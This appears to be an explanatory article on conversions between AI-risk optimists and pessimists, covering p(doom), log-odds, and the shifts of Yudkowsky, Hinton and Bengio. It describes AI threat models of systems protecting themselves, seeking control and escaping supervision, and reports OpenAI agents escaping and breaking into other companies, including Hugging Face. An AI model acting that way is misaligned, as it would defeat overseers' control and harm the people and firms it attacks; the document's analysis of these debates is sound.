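# Changing Sides on AI Risk: Conversions and Defections Between Optimists and Pessimists

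## The camps and what counts as changing camp

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Researchers, company founders, investors and writers disagree about how large the risk is and what to do about it, and some have changed sides. The dispute has intensified since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

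Optimists think such a catastrophe is unlikely and mostly want AI development to continue or speed up. Pessimists consider it a serious possibility and mostly want restraint. Their opponents often call them "doomers", and a few have adopted the word.

### What each camp usually believes

Pessimists argue that AI systems will come to exceed human ability in nearly every kind of thinking (superintelligence), perhaps within years, and that nobody yet knows how to make such a system reliably pursue what its makers intend (the alignment problem). In their view, a system with some other aim would tend to protect itself and seek control, because both help with almost any aim (instrumental convergence), and there might be no second attempt after a failure. The starkest version of the case is a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. *If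 Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), by Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, reviews the year since and lists the AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI and hacked other companies.

Optimists start from the benefits of AI. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) lists medical advances, higher productivity and living standards, and machines to do dangerous work. Some optimists belong to effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement begun in 2022 whose members want AI development to go as fast as possible. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that AI will improve gradually and that people will find countermeasures to its dangers, as they have for earlier technologies. He also expects breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

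That outline of LeCun's reasoning comes from *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which used several language models to extract the premises behind opinions on AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. The paper sorted the premises into definitions, current facts, forecasts, causal beliefs and evaluations. On existential risk it found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones, and the two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible, both treated extinction as unacceptable and agreed about the current state of the technology. One podcast's guests are a narrow sample, but if the finding holds more widely, evidence should be able to change people's minds, because it bears on forecasts and causes more directly than on values.

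Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found a similar split. The answers formed two clusters, one describing AI as a controllable tool that people can switch off if it misbehaves, and the other describing future AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied, so the proportions in each cluster may not hold for AI researchers in general.

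### People who fit neither camp

Even among Field's respondents, the clusters overlapped. About 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both.

Some critics of the AI industry want restraint without expecting extinction. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) cites the technology critic Paris Marx, who regards the apocalypse as a science-fiction story that advertises the companies' products and plays down more ordinary harms. The research institute DAIR would refuse harmful systems even when they could be built, and *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) places it outside both the existential-risk and techno-optimist visions. Texas Public Radio describes the populist right in the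 United States as a separate group, worried about what powerful AI corporations could do to the economy.

Some people both fear AI and build it. eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) classes Dario Amodei as a doomer, although he runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. It places OpenAI, Google and Microsoft in a cautious middle group. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed defensive acceleration (d/acc), which would speed up technologies that favour defence over attack.

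Some people have not made up their minds. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed in 2026 to advise a new AI safety institute, and he explains in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) that he accepted because he does not know how worried he ought to be. A person who leaves one camp can easily become undecided rather than join the other.

### Four things that can change, and one that only looks like change

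A position on AI risk has at least four parts: the probability of catastrophe, timelines (estimates of when AI will match or exceed human ability), how good or bad the possible outcomes would be, and the preferred policy. A person can change their mind about one of these while their views on the others stay roughly the same.

Zack Korman, a cybersecurity entrepreneur, changed his mind about how likely AI doom is. In 2016 he was reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and worrying about doom, according to Shapira in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*. He still supports AI safety, but he now expects security failures to give people plenty of chances to learn, fight back and stop a dangerous project.

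Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, changed his timeline but stayed in the pessimist camp. He had come to expect the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve themselves, later than 2027, but in November 2026 he wrote that it would happen in 2027 "after all". Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as scared, sad and angry about it.

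Values are harder to isolate, but a debate between the podcaster Liron Shapira and the AI commentator Prakash Narayanan comes close. Narayanan expects AI to begin improving itself within a year, so his timelines are as short as Kokotajlo's. As Shapira, in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, reports, he also sees a 5% chance that silicon hardware will have replaced all human bodies by 2050. Yet he puts the probability of doom by that date at "literally zero". Evidently he does not count the silicon future as doom. Suppose he came to see it as the end of humanity: his figure would rise from zero to at least 5%, and nothing in his picture of what will happen would have changed. (One could also call this a change of definition. What counts as human survival is partly a question about words and partly one about what is worth keeping.)

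People who see much the same danger can still disagree about policy. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to pace its progress. In *P(doom)*, the software developer Armin Ronacher (2026) shares the essay's observations and largely shares its concerns, but describes feeling "in strong opposition to it". If either man persuaded the other, the one persuaded would change his position on policy but hardly change his beliefs about the danger.

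A conversion is a documented move from one camp to the other. A person makes a partial shift when they change a probability estimate, a predicted date or a policy position but stay in the same camp, as Kokotajlo did.

Disclosure differs from conversion because the person says in public what he or she already believed in private. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger's words were "we really do earnestly believe", which is how people report an opinion they already hold. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that the two men's claims were nothing new, though a reader meeting them for the first time could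 mistake them for a change of heart inside the industry. Disclosure and conversion can also happen together. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 partly to speak freely about a danger he had only recently come to think urgent.

The two are often impossible to tell apart from outside. Koçak and colleagues caution that the reasoning people express in their data may not be the private reasoning that produced their opinion, and that caution also applies here.

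### p(doom) and log-odds

A person's p(doom) is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Field cites figures from effectively zero (LeCun) to 99% (Yampolskiy). Such figures mean little without a defined event and a deadline. Harford (2026) takes these two requirements from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock in *The problem with P(doom)*.

Hubinger's figure specifies both an event, the death of all humans, and a deadline, ten years. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, gave a figure of about 20% in November 2026, twice Hubinger's. In the sentence that Wennerberg quotes, Shlegeris meant the chance that, within a year, problems with misaligned AI stop people from going about life normally, whether through death, enslavement or collateral damage such as a major war. The two figures cannot be ranked because Shlegeris's event is much broader and his deadline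 much nearer. Hinton, who called a 10% p(doom) "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview, added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

A deadline also ties p(doom) to timelines. Suppose someone thinks superintelligence has a 25% chance of arriving within ten years and, if it arrives, a 40% chance of causing catastrophe soon afterwards. Leaving aside other routes to disaster, their ten-year p(doom) is 0.25 × 0.40, or 10%. If rapid progress then raises the 25% to 75%, their p(doom) rises to 30%, even though they have learned nothing new about alignment and still put the risk from a superintelligence at 40%.

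Percentage points are a poor measure of how far somebody has moved. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p))

Moving from 1% to 10% and moving from 41% to 50% are both changes of nine percentage points, but the first changes the odds much more. It raises them elevenfold, from 1:99 to 1:9, while the second raises them by a factor of about 1.4, from about 0.69:1 to 1:1. The log-odds rise by about 2.40 in the first case and 0.36 in the second.

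This scale is preferable because it fits Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Under the rule, a person multiplies the old odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if catastrophe is coming divided by its probability otherwise. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so equal steps in log-odds stand for equally strong evidence. Moving from 1% to 10% requires evidence that is eleven times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it isn't, while moving from 41% to 50% requires evidence that is only 1.44 times as probable.

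A large change in log-odds does not always mean that someone has changed camp. Going from 0.01% to 0.1% raises the log-odds by 2.30, nearly as much as going from 1% to 10%, but the person still thinks catastrophe very unlikely. Very small probabilities are also often rough guesses, so a large change between them may reflect a passing mood. Narayanan's "literally zero" has log-odds of minus infinity, which no finite likelihood ratio can change.

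### Testing a claimed conversion

Five things need checking in every case: a dated statement from before the change, another from after it, the reason the person gives, what the person gained or lost by changing, and whether the change lasted.

The earlier statement is most often missing. Borretti's *The Education of a Doomer* (2026) opens each part with what he believed as an optimist, which is more than most converts offer. But he wrote it after changing his mind, and hindsight can make an old opinion seem neater than it was, so what he published at the time is better evidence. Ronacher wrote down his views in September 2026 partly so that he could look back at them in a year or two, and if he ever changes camp, that post will be a record of his earlier position. Mother Jones reports that some formerly more sceptical observers have "partially changed tune", but it does not name them, so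 their earlier statements can't be checked.

Comparing the two statements also helps avoid mistaking a change of label for a change of view. Narayanan removed "e/acc" from his X profile after deciding that the movement was not for him, but he remains an optimist.

It helps to compare a person's stated reason for changing sides with what they stood to gain or lose. Jacob Tsimerman announced in the summer of 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety. Few people leave such a successful career, and the sacrifice is some evidence that he means what he says about the danger. However, Gowers records that Tsimerman was not only very worried about AI but also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed, so he gave up less than it appears. Money and influence can draw people to either side. eNCA notes that accelerationists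 make their fortunes from AI's success, while they accuse the doomers of fronting for companies that want regulation to crush rivals. These motives affect how much weight an onlooker can give to someone's change of opinion, but not whether the new opinion is correct.

It takes time to learn whether a change lasted. Kokotajlo moved his date later and then earlier again. Tsimerman had made his decision only a few months before Gowers wrote about it.

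### Why famous converts cannot give a rate

Well-documented cases can establish that particular people changed camp, but not how often people do, because the public hears of converts precisely because they converted. Prospect remarks on how odd it was that the resignation of one junior researcher, Coxon, set off weeks of argument about extinction. Reporters had no reason to write about colleagues who held the same job and kept the same opinions all summer.

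Nobody can calculate what share of people changed camp, because nobody has a list of the group the converts came from. Ten known converts would be 10% of a group of 100 people but 0.1% of a group of 10,000. A few people are well known for not changing camp. One is LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio but did not follow them when they turned to concern in 2023. Another is the psychologist Steven Pinker, at least according to Alexander's hostile *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In Alexander's account, Pinker has doubted since 2019 that each new generation of models would lead to a more intelligent one. Both men are visible because they argue in public, while a researcher who thought catastrophe unlikely in 2020, still thinks so and has never posted about it would be missing from any collection of known cases.

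The same filter distorts comparisons between the two directions. An insider who announces that AI may kill everyone gets news coverage, while a worried student who gradually stops worrying usually tells only a few friends. Korman's change is on record because he became prominent on Twitter and then agreed to a debate. A longer list of converts to pessimism could therefore mean that more people move that way, or only that their moves attract more attention.

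Estimating how often people change camp requires choosing the people before knowing who will change, then asking them all the same questions at two dates far enough apart for opinions to move. Field asked each expert the same questions twice, but within a single survey, before and after a short reading passage.

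## Eliezer Yudkowsky: from building superintelligence to warning against it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known pessimist about AI, spent his late teens and early twenties trying to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible. In his 1996 online essay *Staring into the Singularity*, he wrote that humanity's only responsibility was to produce something smarter than itself, which could deal with any problems after that. (The Singularity is the point at which minds greater than ours take over the course of events.) In 2000, he and Brian and Sabine Atkins, who provided the funding, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to build such a mind.

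He says he gave up that plan in late 2002. He told the story in a series of essays published in September 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias and now archived on LessWrong, the forum he founded. He treats his former selves almost as other people, giving them names like "Eliezer1997".

Yudkowsky recalls in *Raised in Technophilia* that at nine he read Jerry Pournelle's *A Step Farther Out*, a reply to forecasts of famine and exhausted resources. He came to see history as a long fight between the engineers who had raised living standards and the people who had opposed vaccination and steam engines. When people said that technology has risks as well as benefits, he suspected them of seeking applause or trying to regulate technology out of existence. He still held some of that suspicion in 2008, when he cited an estimate that slow drug approval in the United States prevents 5,000 casualties a year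 and causes at least 20,000.

### The argument for speed

Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, reconstructs the case he made in 1997. With its hidden assumption written in as step 5, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Either life has a meaning, so that some things really are right, or it has none.
2. If it has none, every outcome is worth zero and nobody's choices matter, so that possibility drops out of any calculation about what to do.
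3. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning, although they don't know what it is.
4. Philosophers have failed to find it in 2,500 years, so the problem is probably too hard for humans and needs a superintelligence.
5. A superintelligence that worked out what was right would do it.
6. Building one is therefore right, and the sooner the better, because people are dying and another technology might destroy everyone first.

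Let q be the probability that something really is right, and D the value gained by building a superintelligence if so. The expected gain is

q × D + (1 − q) × 0 = qD

which is positive for any q above zero, however small, as long as D is positive. Step 5 makes D positive. It also disposes of the obvious objection, that the superintelligence might kill everyone. If it did, then either killing everyone was right or nothing was, and in the second case the objector had no grounds for complaint.

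Step 2 is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky later noticed that the trick also works if every outcome is worth 100, and he concluded that he had been thinking of utility as a substance that outcomes contain. In decision theory, utility measures what somebody prefers. People would still prefer to stay alive in a universe without objective meaning, so for them the second term is not zero. Step 5 was the worse mistake, and he says he never noticed he was assuming it.

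### Doubts that left the plan standing

Yudkowsky's views began to shift in 1997 or 1998, in a debate about molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build things atom by atom. Other enthusiasts were saying that people could easily defend themselves against it. Yudkowsky replied that attack had beaten defence since 1945 and that diamond walls would not stop a nuclear weapon. While winning that argument, he noticed for the first time that the survival of intelligent life was at stake. He concluded that AI had to arrive before nanotechnology. The fear of extinction gave him a new reason for the plan he already had and made him keener on speed.

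Then, in 2000, Yudkowsky began to have a doubt about AI itself. Superintelligences might not get their motives from pure logic, in which case somebody would have to write a fallback morality into the machine. He thought this was a small flaw in a nearly perfect theory and might have let it go, but Brian Atkins was supporting him out of altruism, and he felt that Atkins should never have cause to regret it. So he began trying to specify a morality in terms a programmer could use, which he had not needed to do while he expected the machine to supply its own.

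By 2001 he was calling the precaution Friendly AI. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes it as his contingency plan for "the unlikely event that life turns out to be meaningless". The plan let him doubt his old theory without giving up hope for the future, and he could concede a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%.

He came to think that this gradual retreat had done harm as well as good, because no single step was large enough to make him reconsider his strategy. He dropped a 1999 scheme for an open-source Manhattan Project that would try every promising method at once, but otherwise he defended his old strategy. The Institute would still start coding as soon as it had the money and share everything it learned, and he kept repeating the standard arguments against banning new technologies. Even in 2002 he thought the 1997 plan might have worked.

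### The premise that failed

That year he was writing a paper on how natural selection had produced human intelligence. Emil Gilliam, who read the draft, asked whether his ideas for AI stuck too closely to the human mind, and he dismissed the question. Yudkowsky writes in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that a science-fiction story he was trying to write changed his mind. Its plot depended on a physical effect that forced a particular outcome without thinking or evolving.

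He now saw human intelligence, natural selection and his plot device as examples of what he called an optimization process, meaning anything that squeezes the future into a narrow range of possible outcomes. An artificial one needs a model that predicts the result of each available action and a utility function that scores those results. It takes the action with the best score, so the same machinery with a different utility function would steer towards a different future.

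Nothing in that design makes the function change as the machine gains knowledge. A machine that scores futures by the number of paperclips in them could learn everything about ethics, and it would use what it learned to predict how people will behave. Step 5 therefore fails, because the machine can know what is right without being moved by it. This contradicts moral internalism, the view that a sincere judgement of what is right always carries some motivation.

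Yudkowsky then re-examined his 1997 design and concluded that it would have wiped out humanity for nothing. If the design was coherent enough to do anything, it would have turned everything within reach into generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use. This would have been an example of instrumental convergence in a machine that was still searching for its purpose.

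In this account, Yudkowsky changed his mind over about five years through an argument about nanotechnology, an ethical concern about a donor and an unfinished story, rather than in response to a new AI system.

### Could a superintelligence know what is right and not care?

Some people still hold the premise Yudkowsky gave up. *The Superwisdom Thesis*, an undated forum post, claims that any system able to keep improving itself must recognise patterns in logic, beauty and ethics, and so could not keep a goal that conflicts with what it recognises as valuable. This assumes the point in dispute, since a system might recognise a value without adopting it.

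Moral philosophy offers a better defence. On one view, being intelligent means responding to reasons. Evidence is a reason to believe something, and another creature's suffering is a reason to act. A mind that responded perfectly to reasons for belief but ignored reasons for action would have a large blind spot, which one would not expect in a superintelligence. A comment under Yudkowsky's essay gives this defence some support. A reader called Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process with a fixed utility function, and had seen no evidence that minds which rewrite themselves tend to become one. If they don't, a mind might revise its aims as it reasons, as people sometimes do. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximise a utility function, but stood by the insight.

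This defence might well hold for some minds, but the argument for speed worked only if it held for all of them, because the plan was to build any superintelligence by whatever method worked first. If people could build even one kind that understands ethics but doesn't care about it, then it matters a great deal which kind they build, and rushing is no longer safe.

The failure of step 5 shows that a dangerous superintelligence is possible, but not that people are likely to make one. Yudkowsky gave the economist Bryan Caplan, who doubted the danger, a list of premises and asked which he denied. The first item included "AIs are not automatically nice; moral internalism is false", the reverse of what Yudkowsky had assumed in 1997. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice but said the rest of the item was too full of jargon for him to be sure. The two men could agree that far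 and still disagree about the risk. Several alignment researchers, including Alex Turner, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, later rejected Yudkowsky's arguments about the systems people actually build.

In the 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky argues that comparative advantage does not guarantee that a superintelligence with no morals would keep humans for trade. The principle holds that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky replies that it did not save horses from the glue factory once cars arrived. It applies only to how workers are used while they go on existing, and does not ensure that their work is worth more than the land and sunlight they take up.

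### Checking his story against the documents

Nearly everything above about 1997 to 2002 comes from Yudkowsky himself, writing about six years later on a blog about clear thinking. He drew a lesson for his readers from each stage, which gave him a reason to make his former self seem more foolish, and the turning point sharper, than they really were. He also worked from memory and could not bear to reread his old writing. He was unsure of the order of events and even of the years, and people who had been there had already corrected him once. A commenter thought that most of the change had happened about a year earlier than Yudkowsky said.

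The surviving texts support the general outline of his account. His 1996 essay shows his early enthusiasm. In 1999 he predicted that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default cause human extinction, which fits the scare he describes. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) cites that forecast to question how far people should trust his current ones. Its author later wrote, however, that a second version should either drop the general claim about deference or defend it more explicitly. One reader of the 2008 essays remembered that Yudkowsky's home page still linked to his old theory of morality in 2001.

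His writing from 2001 fits that account less well. In the abstract of *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky asks whether a new mind would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and promises to describe the design features needed to make it benevolent. That does not sound like insurance against an unlikely event. His views may have changed more by 2001 than he remembered, as the commenter thought, or he may have presented the danger as central in public while still treating it as a side issue in his plans.

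Yudkowsky was using the new vocabulary by May 2004. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) warns that "Artificial Intelligence" is a misleading name for what he has in mind and that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. The documents therefore date the change to between 2001 and 2004. We can't confirm from them that a story prompted it, because he never released the story and people are sometimes wrong about why they changed their minds. Even the 2008 essays have changed slightly since they were written. In one online edition, he describes planning in 2001 for "MIRI" to start coding, but the Institute didn't take that name (Machine Intelligence Research Institute) until 2013.

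### What the Institute did instead

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dates the break to late 2002 and writes that he had to stop and say he was not ready to write code. Saying so lowered his standing among people who hoped to build human-level AI, since they respected projects that had programmers or were at least asking for funding. He had also been telling himself that a careful team should hurry because careless ones would otherwise win. He now thought that even the best team in the world could kill everyone if its best was not good enough.

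The Institute still hoped for a superintelligence, but it now meant to work out how to make one safe before anybody built it. A commenter under the essay called this order risky, arguing that somebody else would probably build the first powerful system in the meantime, and that imperfect safeguards on that system would be better than none.

By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer assumed that his own organisation would build superintelligence. Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records him saying that it need not be built "in MIRI's basement", provided the project that built it was far more concerned about safety than any he could see at the time. He saw little hope in handing a set of results to some random project that was about to destroy the world. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would prioritise policy and public communication over its technical research.

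His views on policy changed much later than his beliefs about the danger. In 2008, years after deciding that superintelligence would kill everyone by default, he still thought technology enthusiasts were more or less right about the harm regulation does, and he doubted that governments could do anything sensible about Friendly AI. He did not call for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs until March 2023, in *Time* magazine.

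In their 2025 book, he and Soares predicted that superhuman AI would kill everyone and called for an international agreement against building it. He still held that position in the 2026 review.

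## Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio turned to concern in 2023; Yann LeCun did not

Yudkowsky changed his mind without any new AI system to prompt him. Twenty years later, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio changed theirs after OpenAI released ChatGPT and then, in March 2023, a stronger model, GPT-4. Yann LeCun saw the same systems and kept his opinion. The three had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning. Today's AI depends on this technique, which involves training large neural networks.

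The split between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun is about as close to a natural experiment as this subject offers. All three understand neural networks as well as anybody, had similar reputations to protect, and were looking at the same products. Ignorance of the technology can't explain any of their views.

### Hinton and the advantage of digital copies

Hinton announced in early May 2023, at 75, that he was leaving Google, where he was a vice president and engineering fellow. He gave his age as one reason, according to Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Another was that he had changed his mind about how human and digital intelligence compare, having long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain. He described that earlier view only after dropping it, but giving up a senior post is some evidence that the change was real, even if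 he had less career left to lose at that age than a younger colleague. He thought Google had done nothing wrong.

Hinton's argument starts from the fact that a trained neural network is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that set the strengths of the connections between artificial neurons. Any suitable computer with the same numbers runs the same model. A developer can therefore make thousands of identical copies, train each on different material and merge the resulting changes, so that every copy has what all of them learned. Hinton said, "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it."

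Brains can't do this because no two have the same wiring, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head. A physicist who wants to pass on quantum mechanics has to explain it slowly in words. In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio credits the argument to a talk Hinton gave in Cambridge that May and puts human speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, reading out a trillion parameters of 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years.

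Hinton added that language models have far fewer connections than a brain but contain perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. A model can also outlast its hardware, because people can load its weights onto another machine if the first one breaks. He concluded that digital intelligence would probably overtake biological intelligence, and he called it a fairly imminent existential threat.

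The comparison of brains and computers gives a reason to expect AI to become more capable than people, but it doesn't show what a more capable system would try to do or whether people could stop it. Hinton argued separately that somebody will sooner or later give AI systems the ability to set their own subgoals, and that gaining control will be one of those subgoals. This argument, known as instrumental convergence, would apply equally to a machine that nobody could copy. Bengio also made the two points separately. He used digital hardware to explain why AI would pass the human level, and he concluded only after reading more about AI safety that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

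Copying does matter for control in smaller ways. A system that can run on any suitable machine is harder to switch off once it has escaped, and if one copy learns how to avoid supervision, that knowledge could spread to the rest. But copying also lets the people in charge test one copy before releasing the others, restore an earlier version, or send a correction to every copy at once. Copying can make control harder or easier depending on who does it, so someone could accept everything Hinton said about brains and computers and remain an optimist.

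### Hinton's estimates and proposals since 2023

In May 2023 Hinton said he wished he had a remedy to offer, but he did not. He thought that stopping AI development might be rational, but that expecting it to happen was naive because companies and countries were competing.

Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, reports that in June 2025 Hinton put the chance of AI displacing and wiping out humans at 10% to 20%. At a conference in Las Vegas that August, he said developers should give AI "maternal instincts" so that it cares about people as a mother cares about her child. He expected any clever enough agent to acquire two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control, and he thought people who tried to dominate such a system would fail. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one was a baby and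 its mother. He said most AI systems with maternal instincts would not want to get rid of them, because they would not want people to die.

That last step applies instrumental convergence to a good goal. A system that wants people to live has a reason to protect that wish, just as a system with a harmful aim has a reason to protect its aim. The argument explains why a maternal instinct might last once a system had it, but not how a developer would instill it or how anyone would check that the result was care rather than an imitation of it.

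Hinton had developed the idea further by the time he spoke in New York in the spring of 2026. He recommended choosing training data as carefully as a parent chooses a child's first books, and complained that almost nobody was putting effort into making AI that cares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*). He blamed competition, saying that rivalry between bands of apes had made humans loyal to their own group and nasty to others, and that he expected rivalry between companies to produce AI that isn't nice to people.

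The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that language-model researchers are creating interactive fiction, trained to predict what real beings would say, and not beings themselves. Lichtenberg thinks the problem is much less urgent if Marcus is right. That would remove a reason to worry about how people treat AI, but it would reduce the danger by less than Lichtenberg thinks. A program with no inner life could still break into a computer, and an agent that seeks control because control helps with its task would be dangerous whether or not it felt anything.

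Lichtenberg gives Hinton's estimate as a 10% to 20% chance of extinction within 30 years, the same range as in 2025 but with a time frame added. A range this wide can hide a change of opinion. The odds at 20% are 2.25 times the odds at 10%, so moderately strong evidence could have moved him from one end to the other without changing what he says in public.

Hinton's tone did change. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing on the dangers of AI for 16 September 2026, and *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists Hinton among the speakers. Asked how long Congress had to act, he answered, "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year." He also said that AI was now designing better AI. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*, he described the July break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform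 for sharing AI models, as a "little Chernobyl."

Someone can grow more alarmed without raising their estimate of the risk. Hinton told reporters that forecasts once put superintelligence 30 or 50 years away, then 10 or 20, and that many researchers now expected it in a few. Someone who already expected it in 15 years need not raise a 30-year risk estimate much when the date moves closer. But an earlier date leaves less time to prepare, so if preparation reduces the danger, the estimate should have risen at least a little.

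Hinton's views on policy have changed more than his estimate of the risk. In 2023 he thought a halt unrealistic. In September 2026 he said "We need to slow down", and in October he joined 400 scientists who wanted a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). He also wants an independent authority, like the one that approves medicines in the United States, to require statistical evidence that a model does more good than harm before its release. In Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he denies being a doomer and says AI could do great good, though humanity might have been better off without it. He still belongs with the pessimists, because he puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more and wants a slowdown.

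### Bengio: accepting an argument and acting on it

Bengio wrote at length about his change of view within months of it. He began by correcting a headline from May 2023, when the BBC reported that he felt "lost" over his life's work. Bengio says he never told anyone that. He had said that the situation was emotionally hard for people who, like him, had built a career and an identity around doing something useful.

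For most of a career that started in 1986, Bengio had treated AI as pure science. Once companies took up deep learning, he thought more about its effects on society. His discussions with colleagues in the social sciences and humanities led to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018, and from 2020 to 2022 he led a working group on responsible AI at an international partnership. He wanted rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and he expected AI to be good for the world with measures like these.

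Bengio already knew the case for pessimism by then. He had read and evaluated a draft of *Human Compatible*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, before it was published in 2019. The book argues that superhuman systems could escape human control if their behaviour did not match what people intended. Bengio followed the reasoning and became more aware of the risk, but he carried on with his research and still felt good about it, "somehow looking the other way", as he put it.

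Many of his colleagues shared his reasons for doing so. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that he found it hard to feel threatened by them. He expected society to benefit greatly long before any danger arrived. Since dangerous systems would probably look quite different from existing ones, designing safety measures for them seemed premature.

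When ChatGPT came out, Bengio looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed than reassured, because it had more or less mastered language, which he had not expected. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, although its developers had probably changed little besides using more computing power and more or better data. That progress challenged the argument in Bengio's own papers that neural networks lacked some ingredient needed for such reasoning. He had also spent more than two years on a method that might supply it. If scale was already improving reasoning and his own research could improve it further, human-level AI might be near.

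Bengio cut his estimate from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. Counting from August 2023, that is a 90% chance of arrival between 2028 and 2043, with the other 10% covering an earlier date, a later one or none. These numbers were approximate, and in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he gives his old range as 20 to 100 years and calls the new one a 95% interval, though there he is forecasting superhuman AI. The direction and rough size of the change are clear, but the difference between 90% and 95% means little.

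His concern grew gradually during the winter and spring of 2023. He signed the open letter asking developers to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4, and he read more about AI safety. He often thought about his grandson, who was 20 months old at the time of the essay. He now predicted that human-level AI would probably arrive when the boy was between about 7 and 22.

The *FAQ* contains a formula that helps to show what had changed. Bengio asks readers to suppose that governments bring in no relevant new rules, and then to estimate four probabilities:

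- A: within ten years, people know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, somebody deliberately tells such an AI to do something catastrophic.
- C: given A, somebody instructs one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: given A and either B or C, existing defences prevent a catastrophe.

The risk is then

A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D)

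If B and C are independent, the middle term is the chance that at least one of them happens. Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10%, B and C are each 50%, and D is 80%. The risk is then 0.10 × 0.75 × 0.20, or 1.5%. If a surprising chatbot raises A to 60% and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 9%.

Russell's book had mainly addressed whether highly capable AI would be dangerous. Bengio accepted that it would be, but he thought it very unlikely to arrive soon, so the risk seemed small and distant. ChatGPT and GPT-4 made an early arrival seem more likely to him. On this reading, his position before 2023 was reasonable, because it makes sense to spend less time on a distant danger than on a near one. The book also prepared him for the new evidence, since someone who had never accepted that such AI would be dangerous might have found GPT-4 impressive but not alarming.

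Bengio himself is less forgiving. He wrote in the essay that people want to see themselves as good and find it painful to think that their work may contribute to something greatly destructive, so they brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. His later account is harsher. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to AI researchers, Bengio (2026) says that he fell into motivated reasoning and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He now says that when ChatGPT came out, he felt he had no choice.

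The essay is the better source on how quickly he changed his mind, because he wrote it within a year of the events and it describes months of hesitation, including the search for failures. It is harder to choose between the two explanations of his motive, because both predict what he did, which was to set the danger aside while it looked remote and take it up when it looked close. He acknowledged in 2023 that biases were probably still affecting his thinking, and by 2026 his reputation was tied to warning about AI.

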